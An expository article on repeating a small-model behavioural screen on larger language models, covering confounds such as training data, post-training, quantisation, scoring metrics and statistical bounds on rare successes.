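# Repeating a small-model behavioural test on a larger language model: what the comparison shows

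## What a behavioural screen is and why it is repeated on a larger model

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers often want to know whether a model shows a particular behaviour, such as noticing a contradiction or giving way to a user who is wrong. The quickest way to find out is a behavioural screen, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that takes little compute to run. Researchers commonly run the screen on a small model first and then repeat it on a larger model of the same family. If the small model fails and the larger one passes, the small model may have been too small to show the behaviour, but the two scores alone do not establish this.

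### A screen in miniature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model notices contradictions in short texts. She writes 40 test items, each a note of about five sentences, two of which contradict each other. For example, one sentence says a meeting is on Tuesday, and another three lines later says it is on Thursday. For each test item she writes a control item, which is the same note with the contradiction corrected. The model reads one note at a time, followed by the question "Does this note contradict itself? Answer yes or no." She scores only the first word of the reply. She decides in advance that the model passes if it answers "yes" to at least 12 more contradictory notes than controls. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would pass fewer than one screen in a hundred.

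A small model answers "yes" to 38 of the 40 contradictory notes and 37 of the 40 controls. The share of "yes" answers on the controls is the false-alarm rate, and here it is so high that the 38 "yes" answers are not evidence that the model detects contradictions. The researcher has a null result, meaning one she cannot tell apart from chance or from the control condition. A larger model of the same family answers "yes" to 34 contradictory notes and 3 controls, so it passes easily even though it flagged fewer contradictory notes than the small model.

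### The models under test

A model's size is its number of parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the numerical components that a model learns from data during training and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when the model picks up patterns from a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model with further examples or with rewards for good responses. The result is usually an instruction-tuned model, which answers a question where a base model might just carry on writing the note. That alone would make the contradiction screen a poor test of a base model.

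A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use the term for models that share central parts of their training recipe (the architecture, data, random seeds and whatever else the developer controls). Models in a family can still differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data. Hu and Frank (2024) report in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that all three sizes of Llama-2 were trained on two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas Gemma 2B was trained on two trillion and Gemma 7B on six trillion. Comparing the two Gemma models therefore also compares different amounts of training. Three or more sizes of one family, tested in the same way, make a size ladder, as in an introspection test on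 six sizes of Qwen2.5.

What a model can do under good conditions is its capability; what it tends to do when left to itself is its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of a test item makes the probability of success σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

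P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is now likely only when θ, the strength of the tendency, lies between the limits b₁ and b₂. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious agent takes the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages correctly.

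The count of 38 against 37 is consistent with two explanations of why the small model failed the screen. The model, which answered "yes" to nearly everything, may be unable to compare two dates, or it may have a strong tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, which would hide any ability it had.

### Why screens start small

Each item in a screen costs little to run, but eighty notes in five wordings, with twenty repetitions of each, come to 8,000 runs. A researcher who then finds a fault in the scoring rule has to start again, which is an annoyance on a small model but can use up the budget on a very large one. With small models, researchers can also repeat the training itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of four million parameters in under an hour each on a single graphics processor.

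Access is another reason to use small models. Many have published weights, so a researcher can examine the model's internals and read the probability it gives to every possible next token. Hu and Frank needed those probabilities and therefore could not test models that companies offer only through an online interface.

Small models can be harder to train well, though. Lourie and colleagues chose training settings such as the learning rate at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These models are far smaller than the ones people usually screen for behaviour, so the percentages will not carry over. They are still a reason to ask, when a small model fails, whether its developers trained it as well as a model of its size can be trained.

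### Reasons for repeating the screen

A null result on a small model may be a floor effect, in which the items are so hard for the model that its score is already at the minimum and cannot reflect real differences in ability. König and colleagues point out that emergent abilities, which are behaviours that appear only above a certain model size, cannot be studied in experiments below that size. If a larger model scores above the floor, that at least shows that the items can be passed.

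Positive results need repeating too, because a weak model can pass for an odd reason. One of Hu and Frank's tests uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the solver has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Between these two answers, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting one, while the small models slightly preferred the right one. However, the small models gave far more probability to atypical answers that were neither. They preferred the right answer less because they overrode the tempting one than because the tempting one was not a likely answer for them in the first place.

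Sometimes the aim is to find the model size at which a behaviour appears or disappears. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that act as agents and repeat an action they have just seen fail. Its size comparison goes up to 1.7 billion parameters. The trend runs in one direction over that range, but the paper claims only to have shown "the direction of travel". It does not locate a threshold or test much larger models.

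Finally, the models that most people use are larger than the ones in a first screen. Whether a finding holds across sizes is something that, as König and colleagues stress, small models cannot settle; someone has to run the larger experiment. An example from the survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, shows how far wrong a small model can lead. One team found that training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. A researcher with nothing but the small models would have dropped the technique. (Another team soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different architecture, so even this lesson about size came with a condition attached.)

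### Four possible outcomes

With one small model, one larger model and a pass mark, a repeat can end in four ways.

| Small model | Larger model | At first sight | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The ability needs the larger size | The small model stumbled over the form of the test |
| Fails | Fails | Models of this kind cannot do it | The larger model is still too small |
| Passes | Passes | The behaviour does not depend on size | A cue in the items lets almost any model pass |
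| Passes | Fails | The larger model has lost the ability | The larger model has the ability and by default does something else |

There is direct evidence for the rival explanation of why a small model fails a test that a larger one passes. Hu and Frank tested the same knowledge in 13 base models from five families in two ways. For instance, they asked in words which of two sentences was more grammatical, and they also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The difference in performance between the harder and easier forms of a test, called the demand gap, was generally larger in smaller models. This pattern was statistically reliable in three of four domains and roughly absent in one family, Pythia, so it is a tendency that researchers have to check for in each case.

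In the fail-then-fail pattern, a larger model fails a test that a smaller one also failed. A well-known example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a later model of the same broad design, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. But making a model larger does not always help. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes small models trained from scratch to find paths through a graph. On one version of the task, even the largest model, with 12 layers, could not reliably learn the first step. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding the solution in training, not to a lack of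 capacity.

People question pass-then-pass, where both models pass, less than any other outcome. If the researcher had written every correction in the contradiction screen with the word "still" ("the meeting is still on Tuesday"), both models could pass by reacting to that one word. Items can also be so easy that a pass carries little information. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks and found that 17.3% of the problems were solved by all 31 models.

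A larger model can fail a test that a smaller one passes. Researchers keep finding cases where larger models score worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports it in models that handle images as well as text, and identifies 13 kinds of task where it recurs in at least three of four model families. Some of these declines do not look like lost ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when the outcome pointed the other way. Small models guess, while larger ones score below chance. A model that was only guessing would score at about chance, so one that reliably scores below it must have learned a wrong pattern.

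Hakim tried to undo the decline by telling models to be brief on the 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones. The large models gained 26.3 percentage points, the small ones lost 3.1, and the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. This is a single-author preprint, and because he chose the problems for their gap, some will have been included by chance. Brevity did not help at all on the reading-comprehension problems. But where one instruction restores most of the score, it is wrong to describe the decline as a loss of ability.

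### The inference and its premises

Of the possible outcomes, a fail by the smaller model and a pass by the larger one most readily suggests that the smaller model failed because it lacked capacity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly explains a failed attempt to train a 14B model to repair real software faults as "a capacity mismatch". *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) observes that two smaller models tend to go wrong at consistent points in their reasoning, and concludes that the failures "stem from fundamental capability deficits". Such consistency is evidence against bad luck, but it doesn't show whether a deficit is due to size or training.

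The meaning of "capacity" is less obvious than it looks, but even with an agreed definition, the inference would need three things that the two scores do not provide.

Attributing a difference between two models' scores to size assumes that only size differed. König and colleagues define the effect of a training change a as E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ], the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one fixed recipe ψ. If a is "more parameters", the difference between two scores estimates the effect of size only when the rest of the recipe is the same. The path-finding study nearly meets this condition. On an easier version of the task, it compared models of 1, 2 and 12 layers trained with all other settings identical. The 12-layer model solved the task almost perfectly, while the smaller two got stuck in loops, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference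 to capacity. Released models seldom differ only in size, and the other differences can matter more. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had other language models rate the emotional support that 15 Qwen models gave. The ratings correlated more strongly with model generation than with parameter count, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.57 respectively.

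The inference also assumes that the test measured the same thing in both models, which identical items do not guarantee. The contradiction screen may measure whether the larger model notices contradictions, but only whether the small one can give a considered yes or no at all. Software repair is even harder to interpret, because a failed repair does not show which of several steps went wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes a process in which the model must hold a large body of code in view, find the fault, reason about a fix and edit several files correctly.

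It also assumes that each result would recur. The same paper reports that its 14B model solved some of the faults, "by luck, not dependably". *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, finds the same main kinds of failure in all of them, but more often in the small ones. When models differ in how often they fail, a single attempt by each is weak evidence. If a small model succeeds on 30% of attempts and a larger one on 70%, one attempt each will show the small model failing and the larger one passing 49% of the time, and the reverse 9% of the time, even though both can do the task.

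## Choosing the larger model and keeping everything else the same

The cleanest test of size would be to train two models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods. Few researchers can afford that. The rest have to compare released models, find out what else the developer changed between the two sizes, and work out whether any of those changes could have turned a fail into a pass.

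### Training tokens and compute

The number of training tokens is the easiest difference to check. A common estimate of the computation that goes into training a model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

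The models that Hu and Frank tested in 2024 are old, but they show how a larger model can differ from a smaller one in training data as well as size. Training Gemma 2B on two trillion tokens took about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² operations. Training Gemma 7B on three times as much text took about 2.5 × 10²³. The larger model is 3.5 times the size but used 10.5 times the compute, so a 2B model trained on six trillion tokens might have passed a screen that Gemma 2B fails. The Llama-2 models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so their compute rises only in proportion to their size.

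| Family and sizes | Training tokens | Increase in size | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B to 7B | 2 trillion, 6 trillion | 3.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 2 trillion for both | 10 times | 10 times |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 3 trillion, 2.5 trillion | 7 times | 5.8 times |
| Olmo 3, 7B to 32B | 5.93 trillion, 5.5 trillion | 4.6 times | 4.2 times |

In the first OLMo family, the smaller model was trained on more text than the larger one. This does not weaken a claim that size helped, because extra text cannot explain a better score in the model that had less of it. It helps to check which model each difference on the list favours.

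Olmo 3 is a recent release from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and training code as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of training tokens for the 32B model, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the number for the 7B model. The two counts are close enough that they should rarely explain a difference between these models.

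Training alone can change a model's score substantially, even when its size stays the same. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks the 32B model of the previous generation, OLMo-2, on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The model scored 1.79 after 7,000 training steps, 12.29 after 72,000, and 17.74 at the end of pretraining, after about 722,000 steps.

Because the Allen Institute also releases the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), a researcher can match compute directly. After about 1.3 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 32B had used as much compute as the 7B model's whole pretraining run. If the 32B checkpoint from that point passes the test and the 7B model at the end of pretraining fails, extra compute is not the reason. This comparison puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and a checkpoint from the middle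 has not had that benefit.

### Data, distillation and post-training

Many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, including some instructions and worked reasoning. Midtraining can affect scores more than model size does. In *How2Everything*, OLMo-2 7B scored 22.29 after midtraining, while the 32B model scored 17.74 before midtraining and 35.50 after it. A researcher who compared the midtrained 7B model with the 32B model from before midtraining would have found that the smaller model scored higher.

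Even Olmo 3 uses different training recipes for its two sizes. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B model on 100 billion tokens in the stage that prepares it for long documents, and the 7B on 50 billion, which could matter for any screen with long inputs. They also ran the 32B model's midtraining twice and merged the results. Later, they extended the 32B reasoning model's reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which has no 7B counterpart in the release. Olmo 3.1 Think therefore differs from Olmo 3 Think 7B in the amount of reinforcement learning as well as in size.

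Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family that varies more. The 2.3B, 4.5B and 12B models were pretrained partly on audio, but the two largest were not. The 12B model takes in raw sound and image patches, while the others use separate encoders. The encoders do not run on a text-only screen, but part of the smaller models' training still went to sound. The report gives no token counts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the compute calculation for Gemma 4.

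A small model may also be a reduced copy of a large one. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and distillation trains a small model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) uses both to reduce a Qwen3 model from 30 billion parameters to 3.3 billion, and compares methods after only 0.3 billion tokens of distillation. If such a model failed a screen that its parent passed, the pruning might have removed the ability, or the distillation text might never have required it. A 3.3B model trained from scratch might have passed. Alternatively, a small model that has copied its parent's answers may pass where an ordinary model of that size would fail, making the behaviour look less dependent on size than it is.

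Post-training can produce a size effect more directly. A larger model that was trained more on one-word answers will do better on any screen that scores the first word. A model trained to refuse a certain kind of question will fail a screen made of those questions, whatever its size. Ettinger and colleagues list separate post-training datasets for the 7B and 32B reasoning models, so both possibilities are plausible.

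Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning mode is part of post-training, but the researcher controls it. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) notes that Qwen3-32B users switch it on or off through the chat template, and Gemma 4 has a similar switch in its system prompt. If the larger model reasons at length and the smaller one answers at once, the screen has measured the value of reasoning. Both models should run in the same mode, and preferably in each mode in turn.

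### What the parameter count counts

The parameter counts in two models' names may not be comparable. Qwen3-0.6B stores 1,024 numbers for each of 151,936 vocabulary entries, so roughly 156 million of its 600 million parameters are a look-up table for tokens. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) gives these dimensions and notes that the 0.6B model uses one table for both input and output, while the 14B model has two. Without the tables, the 14B model is about 28 times as large as the 0.6B, rather than 23 times going by their names. Gemma 4's smallest model has 5 billion parameters but is counted as having 2.3 billion "effective" ones, also because of extra look-up tables.

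The discrepancy is much larger in a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. The 5.1 billion figure belongs in the compute formula, but the total is a better guide to how much the model can store.

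Neither the total parameter count nor the number used per token gives a mixture-of-experts model a fixed place on a size ladder. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 4.5B model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Google DeepMind reports a score of 82.6, well above the 4.5B model's 69.4 and close to the dense 31B model's 85.2. On Terminal Bench Hard, where models carry out tasks on a command line, it scores 14.0, below the dense 12B model's 18.0. The simplest approach is to build the ladder from dense models only and report any mixture-of-experts model separately.

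### A research suite or a current family

Pythia is a suite of models built for studying how behaviour changes with size and training. Every size was trained on the same text (207 billion tokens by Hu and Frank's count), and checkpoints are public. This makes it one of the best choices for studying the effect of size itself. But it dates from 2023, and its models were trained on far less text than current ones. When Hu and Frank asked the Pythia models in words which of two sentences was more grammatical, they did not do appreciably better than chance at any size tested. A screen that depends on following instructions may therefore fail on every Pythia model, in which case the comparison would not show how size affects the behaviour.

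A commercial family has the opposite strengths. Its models can do more, and people use them, so a result about them matters even if nobody can say exactly what caused it. Qwen3 comes in six dense sizes from 0.6B to 32B. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for studying the effect of size because of this range, though it also lists a context length of 32,000 tokens for the 1.7B and 4B models and 128,000 for the 8B and 14B. Alibaba has not released the weights of its newer flagship, Qwen4-Max, but has promised smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Qwen's *Collections* page lists a Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8, which, judging by the names of earlier releases, is a mixture-of-experts model in 8-bit form. A researcher who wants dense models in a range of sizes with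 open weights may be better off with Qwen3.

Olmo 3 lies between the two, with current abilities and full documentation but only two sizes.

The safe way to compare sizes is to take both models from the same generation, because a larger model from another generation may differ for reasons other than size. Huang and colleagues found that generation predicted their Qwen ratings better than size did. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* used the 32B and 72B models from Qwen2.5 because Qwen3 had no pair of dense models that large.

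### Base or instruction-tuned models

If both models are base models, post-training cannot explain a difference between them. Instruction-tuned models are better at answering in the form a test requires, and they are the models people use, but each size may have been post-trained differently.

When a developer releases both base and tuned versions of its models, it is worth testing both. If the larger model does better in both versions, post-training is an unlikely cause. If it does better only in the tuned version, post-training is the most likely explanation, although the base models may have had trouble with the test format. Google DeepMind releases every Gemma 4 size in both versions, and *CausalMix* (2026) describes the same for Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B. However, Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3's 32B model has no public base version.

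### Two sizes or a ladder

Comparing two sizes takes little work, but it cannot show a trend. If size had no effect and scores differed only by chance, the larger of two models would still score higher half the time. With three models, scores would increase with size one time in six, and with six models, one time in 720.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison of two models can be, even in Pythia. It measured how well a model's own output scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end of training, the 1B model reached 0.711, the 2.8B 0.968, the 6.9B 0.896 and the 12B 0.909. A researcher who compared only the 1B and 2.8B models would have reported a large benefit from size, while one who compared only the 2.8B and 12B would have reported a decline.

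Three model sizes are a sensible minimum, and more are better where the budget allows. But adding sizes doesn't rule out the effect of another difference that increases with size. If each model was trained on more text than the next smaller one, six scores in perfect order are no better than two at separating the effect of size from the effect of training text. Each model is also the result of a single training run, and a different training seed might have changed its score.

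### A ladder with the rules fixed in advance

Testing a ladder of model sizes gives a researcher many chances to find a pattern after the fact, by changing the pass mark or leaving out a size that doesn't fit. Xun's study, from September 2026, is a useful example of how to prevent this. It examines when in training information becomes readable from a model's internal activations, and when changing those activations begins to change the answer. The study covers six Pythia sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints of each size and four families of task, for 192 combinations in total.

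Xun fixed the measurements, the thresholds and the rule for reaching a verdict before producing any of the data that would decide the question. The rule for size was to fit a line relating the point in training at which the change appeared to the logarithm of the parameter count. A verdict in either direction required a 95% confidence interval for the slope that excluded zero. The protocol also ruled out lowering a threshold or redrawing the grid later, and specified what the paper would claim if there was no verdict.

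None did. The slope was +0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the data are consistent with the change coming later, earlier or at the same point in larger models. The verdict was "indeterminate". Six model sizes from a well-controlled suite were not enough to establish even the direction of the trend, so a comparison of two sizes is unlikely to establish it.

The protocol included a repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 and a rule that a repeat on fewer than three sizes could count as "weak" support at best. The effects on OLMo-2 were in the same direction but smaller, and Xun scored them as weak. Without the rule, the repeat could easily have been called a successful replication.

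Xun also computed a hash of every weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. In one widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, checkpoints with different labels had identical contents. A study that used them would have found no change early in training, and might have attributed this to the model's size. Checking file sizes and confirming that the checkpoints loaded would not have exposed the duplicates. Hashing takes minutes and is worth doing for any set of downloaded models.

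This is a single-author preprint, and its code had not yet been released when it appeared, so its findings need an independent check. The precautions are sound even if the findings turn out to be wrong.

### Settings to fix or report

The models' scores can also differ because of how the models are run. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed one setting at a time while keeping the model's weights fixed. The book is self-published and many of its comparisons come from a single run, but the largest effects are far too big to be noise.

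| Setting | What to do at every size | Effect on unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and chat template | Same wording, inside each model's own template; report both | Qwen3-14B scored 21.1% on a multiple-choice exam when template and scoring method clashed, and 75% to 77% when they matched |
| Examples in the prompt | Same examples in the same order | 35.8% to 69.8% over five orders (Qwen3-8B) |
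| Decoding and software | Same temperature and sampling rules, same program and version | 16.6 points across five programs, in a study that Verma cites |
| Output limit | High enough that almost no reply is cut off; report the share that is | 0.08% at 8 tokens, 93.18% at 1,024 (Qwen3-8B, school mathematics) |
| Precision and quantisation | Same numerical format; name the exact file | Down 3.0 points on programming, up 0.6 on mathematics (Qwen3-14B in 4-bit form) |
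| Grader | Same rule or grading model, checked by hand on a sample from each size | 54.6% to 90.4% from identical replies under three ways of finding the answer |

Using the same token limit for both models can be unfair. At a limit of 256 tokens, Verma's Qwen3-8B had 59% of its replies cut off and scored 51.55%. In a separate run with reasoning switched on, it used all 256 tokens on reasoning, never reached an answer field and scored 8.4%. If a larger model reasoned more briefly, the same limit would cut off fewer of its replies, and the resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of size. The limit should be high enough that neither model reaches it.

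The scoring method needs the same care. The clash that lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. These models come from different families, but the differences suggest that a method that works on one model may not work on the next. Reading twenty replies from each model size by hand would catch a failure as large as Qwen's.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, so larger models tend to be the ones quantised. Gemma 4 31B needs 64 gigabytes in its original 16-bit format and 19.2 in a 4-bit one, while the smallest Gemma 4 needs 4.6 in the original. A researcher with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can therefore run the small model in its original format but the large one only in quantised form. Running the small model in the 4-bit format too removes this difference. The losses Verma measured from quantisation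 were small (the programming loss amounts to five problems out of 164) and did not recur on Mistral-7B, so quantisation will seldom explain a large gap between the models, though it could explain a narrow fail.

### Rescaling an internal intervention

Some tests change a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and look at what happens to its answers. The usual method is to add a vector that points in a chosen direction:

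a → a + λv

Here a is the activation vector, v is a vector of length 1 and λ is the strength. The same λ gives an intervention of a different size relative to a in each model, because the typical length of a differs between them. If that length is 20 in a small model and 100 in a larger one, λ = 10 adds a vector half as long as the activation in the small model and a tenth as long in the larger one. The larger model might then seem less sensitive to the intervention only because the intervention was relatively smaller.

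The remedy is to set λ = αm, where m is the typical activation length at the chosen layer of each model and α is the same for all models. The same α may still affect models differently, so each model should be tested at a range of strengths, including some that clearly change its output. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer shows how much effect any vector of that length would have.

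Xun instead used the same absolute strengths at every size and checkpoint to keep them comparable, but the paper's measurements cast doubt on that reasoning. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation along the chosen direction grew from 0.038 early in training to 2.16 at the end. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times that size at first and less than half of it by the end. The push made answers significantly worse in four of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one possible reason is that it was too strong. The push could also have been too weak in other cases, but Xun reports that where it had no effect, stronger pushes had none either.

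The measurement was also less precise in the larger model. The smallest effect the method could distinguish from noise was about 0.004 in the 160M model and 0.033 in the 12B model. An effect of 0.01 would have been detectable only in the smaller model, so a null result at 12B rules out much less than one at 160M.

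## Scoring the test and deciding how many trials to run

The scoring rule can make two models look further apart than they are, even when they run under identical settings. Suppose the right answer to an item is five tokens long and a reply gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

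| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

A researcher who tested only the first and last of these models would see the success rate rise from almost zero to more than half, even though accuracy per token had less than doubled.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that many reported jumps in ability came from the researcher's choice of metric, though they acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems by edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right, the sharp jump became a gradual rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, at most 5 of 39 preferred metrics showed jumps, and these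 included exact match and multiple choice.

A pass mark has the same effect on a whole screen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how any threshold on a continuous score can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. In the contradiction screen, a model must flag at least 12 more contradictory notes than controls to pass, so one that flags 11 more fails. Each model's difference belongs in the write-up next to its verdict.

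### Four ways to score a reply

| Score | What it can hide in a small model | What it can hide in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Answers that are nearly right | Right answers in an unexpected form |
| Multiple choice | Small gains, which are hard to see above the guessing rate | Whether the model barely preferred the right option or was nearly certain |
| Probability of the right answer | That the model would almost never give this answer unprompted | Anything it works out in a written chain of reasoning |
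| Partial credit | That no answer is actually right | That the one remaining error ruins the answer |

The probability of the right answer can mean several things. *DataDecide* (2025), which uses small models to predict which training data will suit larger ones, separates the raw probability of the right answer from its share of the probability given to all the listed options. Suppose the right answer for a contradictory note is "yes", and a small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, with the rest going to other words. A larger model gives them 0.50 and 0.40. The raw probability of the right answer has risen 25-fold, but its share has fallen from 67% to 56%. Reporting both numbers shows that the larger model is much more likely to answer in the required form but slightly worse at choosing between the two answers.

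The share is also harder to predict from size. In *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) correlated scores on individual questions with training compute. On a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. It was that high for only 40% when the score was the share, because the probability of the wrong options also changes as models grow. Scoring only the model's top choice weakened the correlation further.

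Continuous scores do not remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that Du and colleagues still found jumps between models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters when they scored the probability of the right answer. It also reports that Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in how well models learned facts, even when they measured this by loss. The survey objects to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic because, if the right sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000.

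Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that some of these jumps come from random variation between training runs. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, trained the model further on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions, and repeated this 80 times. The results formed two clusters: some models scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, and others scored at or above the guessing rate of 25%. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the wider dispute over emergence is about more than scoring. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, every run ended up around the guessing rate or above it. Retraining part of a finished model is not the same as training a new one, but the experiment shows that a small model and a larger one can be far apart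 on a continuous score partly because of how one training run turned out.

### What a zero means

If the small model succeeds on none of 200 independent trials, the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known with certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this formula for small tests and recommends the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a simple Bayesian interval.

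A model with success rate p scores zero on 200 trials with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, which gives an upper bound on the true rate, since a higher rate would make a zero surprising. A shortcut for this bound is 3/n, where n is the number of trials. It is known as the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same question applies to a screen, because a scoring program that cannot recognise a right answer will report zero for every model.

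Now suppose the larger model succeeds on 12 of its 200 trials, a rate of 6% with a Wilson interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. If the two models had the same true rate, all 12 successes would come from the larger one only about once in 5,000 times, so the small model probably succeeds less often. But its true rate may not be zero, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still score zero on 200 trials 13% of the time.

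### Drawing many more samples

Sampling more replies can distinguish a low rate from an even lower one. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each item until a fixed number r had passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 samples. If that took K samples, they estimated the success rate as r/K. They trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates were around 1 in 100,000 in small models and rose steadily with model size.

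The trend in the smaller models was also used to predict the 2.4B model's results. On a programming test, the predicted success rate was 5.987% and the measured rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate prediction. On a test of naming films from emoji, the same method overestimated the result by 19%. On three of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the smallest models had no successes even at the sampling limit. Their true success rates could still be above zero, but for practical purposes they could not do the tasks.

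A very low success rate can also come from lucky guesses. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by accident. They also say the method does not suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. On a yes-or-no screen, almost any model will give the right answer at least once in 32 attempts.

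Researchers often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for one item:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. On one set of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* reports that the gap between the frontier model GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Tmax-9B narrowed from 17.7 percentage points after one attempt to 8.0 after 32. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B with enough attempts solved more problems than GPT-4o did with one. These results show that the small models can sometimes do the tasks, but not that they are as reliable as the larger ones.

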